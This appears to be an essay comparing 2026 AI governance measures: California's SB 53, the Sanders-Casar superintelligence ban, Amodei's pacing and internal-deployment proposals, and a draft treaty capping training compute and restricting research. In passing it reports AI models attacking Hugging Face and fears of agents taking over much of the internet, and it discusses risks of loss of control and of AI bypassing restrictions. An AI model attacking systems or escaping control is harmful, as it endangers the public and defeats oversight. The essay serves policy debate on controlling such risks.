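*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, explains why Anthropic supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew exactly what form the risks of AI would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have missed the most important risks. Disclosure would provide evidence for better rules later.

Better algorithms can weaken a reporting threshold just as they weaken a cap. Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models, which implies that most of them, including some that advanced the frontier, fall below California's threshold. Anthropic would still have to publish a framework if it had trained even one model above the threshold. By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

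### A bill that covers every stage

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment.

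The bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, describes six "precursor" traits. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, and it counts internal use as deployment. One trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns bypassing restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models can do both. Reason opposes the bill on political grounds, but its conclusion that the bill would outlaw existing AI follows from the sponsors' own description.

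A developer can't escape a ban on abilities by finding a better algorithm, as it could with a FLOP cap. But the developer may not know whether a planned model will have a forbidden trait until after the training run, which is why Scher and colleagues chose to limit FLOP instead. The ban could also discourage developers from testing their models, since they might discover that having them is illegal. The bill partly addresses this by punishing reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer that chose not to test might still be guilty.

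The sponsors compare AI with nuclear weapons, but not with nuclear tests. They describe the maximum sentence of 20 years as similar to existing penalties for "unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". This comparison is consistent with the bill's ban on making or possessing the system, which applies whether or not anyone tests it.

The bill has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. When it was introduced, Cappelletti said it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since called for the next Congress to take up a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Such a bill would mainly restrict internal deployment, the stage at which a developer uses one model to build the next. Reason points out that the present bill mentions recursive self-improvement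 only once and never defines it.

### Amodei's proposals, from June to November

During 2026, Amodei's proposals moved to earlier stages of development, from release to internal use and training. In June, Amodei wanted the government to regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If the risks were unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the release. The threshold would not limit what a company could train.

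Amodei added that stricter rules might become necessary if the most powerful systems came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft. In that comparison, the AI system corresponds to bomb material, and nothing corresponds to a test.

In September, Amodei called for slower development as well as safer release. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability would give researchers time to greatly reduce the risk.

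Under his three-step plan, each company would first give outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, so that they could examine its training as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

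Amodei's November essay turned these ideas into principles for legislation. A company would have to assess the risks each time it started training a new frontier model or deployed one internally. The government could block training, internal deployment or commercial release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland, who quotes these passages, supports the power to block but expects disputes over its use because the science of risk assessment is still so weak.

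Under the proposed speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to make future frontier models more capable. The limit covers only that use, so the company could sell the model to customers on the first day. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. No test ban contains a similar rule, since a country can't use a new warhead to design the next one.

Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a much shorter version, though the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow over time. The company's delay of at least six weeks to its next pre-training run applies to an earlier stage. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary. The delay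 resembles a voluntary moratorium on testing, except that it covers only one run and has no fixed limit on size.

Critics who wanted a much greater slowdown were not satisfied. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait, as well as limits on the computation companies use for AI research and development. Such limits could restrict the small experiments that a cap on individual training runs would not cover.

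Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants development to stop and considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude models might follow once rapid self-improvement begins. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days, and the actual delay could be shorter because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

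Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should be free to go beyond a federal minimum, and that a company that obeys the rules should still be liable if its carelessness causes harm. Liability applies at the end of the development path, after someone has been harmed, though the prospect of a lawsuit may make a developer more careful earlier.

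### One developer under three rules

Suppose a developer plans the training run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the earlier example. Scher and colleagues' draft would forbid the run, which is well above its cap. Neither law's compute threshold would apply, because the run is only 63% of the European threshold and about 6% of California's.

The table below compares three simplified rules. The training cap includes the draft's limits of 10²⁴ FLOP for training and 10²³ FLOP for post-training, but none of its other restrictions. The release ban applies to new models and new versions of old ones.

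| Activity | Training cap alone | Required evaluation before release | Release ban alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planned run | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Research and small experiments | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Post-training the existing model | Up to 10²³ FLOP in a run | Allowed, with evaluation before the new version's release | Allowed, but only for internal use |
| Using the existing model internally | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
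| Using the successor internally | No successor of the planned size | Allowed | Allowed |
| Releasing the successor | No successor of the planned size | Allowed if the results are acceptable | Forbidden |
| Keeping the chips | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The cap restricts this developer most, but it still leaves considerable room for post-training. With 10²³ FLOP, the developer could use reinforcement learning on about 180 billion tokens, if the existing model generates each token once and learns from it once. That would allow about 1.8 million attempts at a hard task if each took 100,000 tokens. It is also unclear from the draft's definitions whether several post-training runs on one model count together. If each run counts separately, ten runs in a row could use 10²⁴ FLOP in total. California's law avoids this problem by adding later training to the original total.

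If evaluation were required only before release, the developer could train the successor and use it internally indefinitely, including to work on the next model, without showing it to any outside evaluator. Amodei's November proposals would close much of this gap by extending risk assessment, and the government's power to intervene, to internal deployment.

The evaluation rule requires a developer to test its model before deploying it, so it is almost the reverse of a test ban, which stops a government from testing a new weapon. The closest nuclear equivalent is a laboratory's certification of a warhead.

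A release ban also limits fielding, but it applies even if the successor does well in every evaluation. The developer could continue development but would lose the income from selling access. It could still sell software or research that the successor had produced, unless the ban also covered the successor's outputs.

The training cap limits the development of a successor model, which is never trained and so can't be evaluated or released. It also limits the proving of a new training method, because the developer's researchers could invent the method and try it in small runs but couldn't find out whether it works at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Weapon designers are similarly restricted under the 1996 treaty, which lets them design a new warhead but not explode it.

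If the developer had finished the run a week before the cap took effect, it could still evaluate, use and release the successor, because the cap would restrict only further training. To stop developers from fielding an existing model, governments would need a rule like Miotti's ban on possession and use, or a ban on release.

### Why the draft restricts research as well

A cap alone would delay this developer's plan without stopping it. If algorithms kept improving at their historical rate, the developer could reach the planned capability without exceeding the cap after about 20 months.

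The existing model could shorten the delay by helping with the research. If it doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the delay would fall to about 10 months. The doubling is only an assumption, but some evidence suggests that AI can have a large effect. According to Reason, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was being used in research and development.

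Article VIII of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would restrict research on much better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

They give three reasons. The first is that algorithms keep improving, so monitors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. If algorithms improved threefold each year, in about two and a half years a single H100 would be as useful for training as 16 are now, and 16 is the number the draft leaves unmonitored. Home computers would eventually become dangerous too. The second reason is that a sudden advance, such as the transformer, might leave little time to tighten the rules. The third is that researchers might find a different kind of AI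 that needed far less computation, which would make a FLOP cap useless.

The example suggests a fourth reason to limit research, which is that if research continued under the cap and the agreement then collapsed, the developer could apply years of new methods at once. It would still have its 16,000 chips and could finish the planned run in less than five days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place shortens the time other countries would have to respond. If governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Research limits partly substitute for dismantling, because a developer that broke the agreement would have to start with old methods.

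The test-ban treaties did not restrict weapons research, so they offer no precedent for the draft's restrictions on AI research. Scher and colleagues instead cite American secrecy law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain information about atomic weapons secret by default, even if a private person produced it. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court decided whether such secrecy violated freedom of speech. A ban on AI research would probably be challenged on similar grounds.

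Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think it is necessary here. The developer example supports their view, because a cap without research limits would gain less than two years. But it would be difficult to define which research to restrict, since a better way to train a medical model may work equally well for a general one. The draft leaves such cases to a division of the treaty's technical body.

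The draft's treatment of internal deployment is a more serious weakness. It lets developers keep using existing models partly because, in August 2025, these models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. A developer might now use such a model to do the forbidden research. Scher and colleagues say it is much harder to check that a running model is not doing dangerous work than to check whether someone is training a new one. They also accept that a model able to automate much of AI development would need controls on its use. According to Amodei, AI was already the main cause of faster progress by September 2026. If he is right, a training cap adopted now would also need limits on how developers use their existing models.
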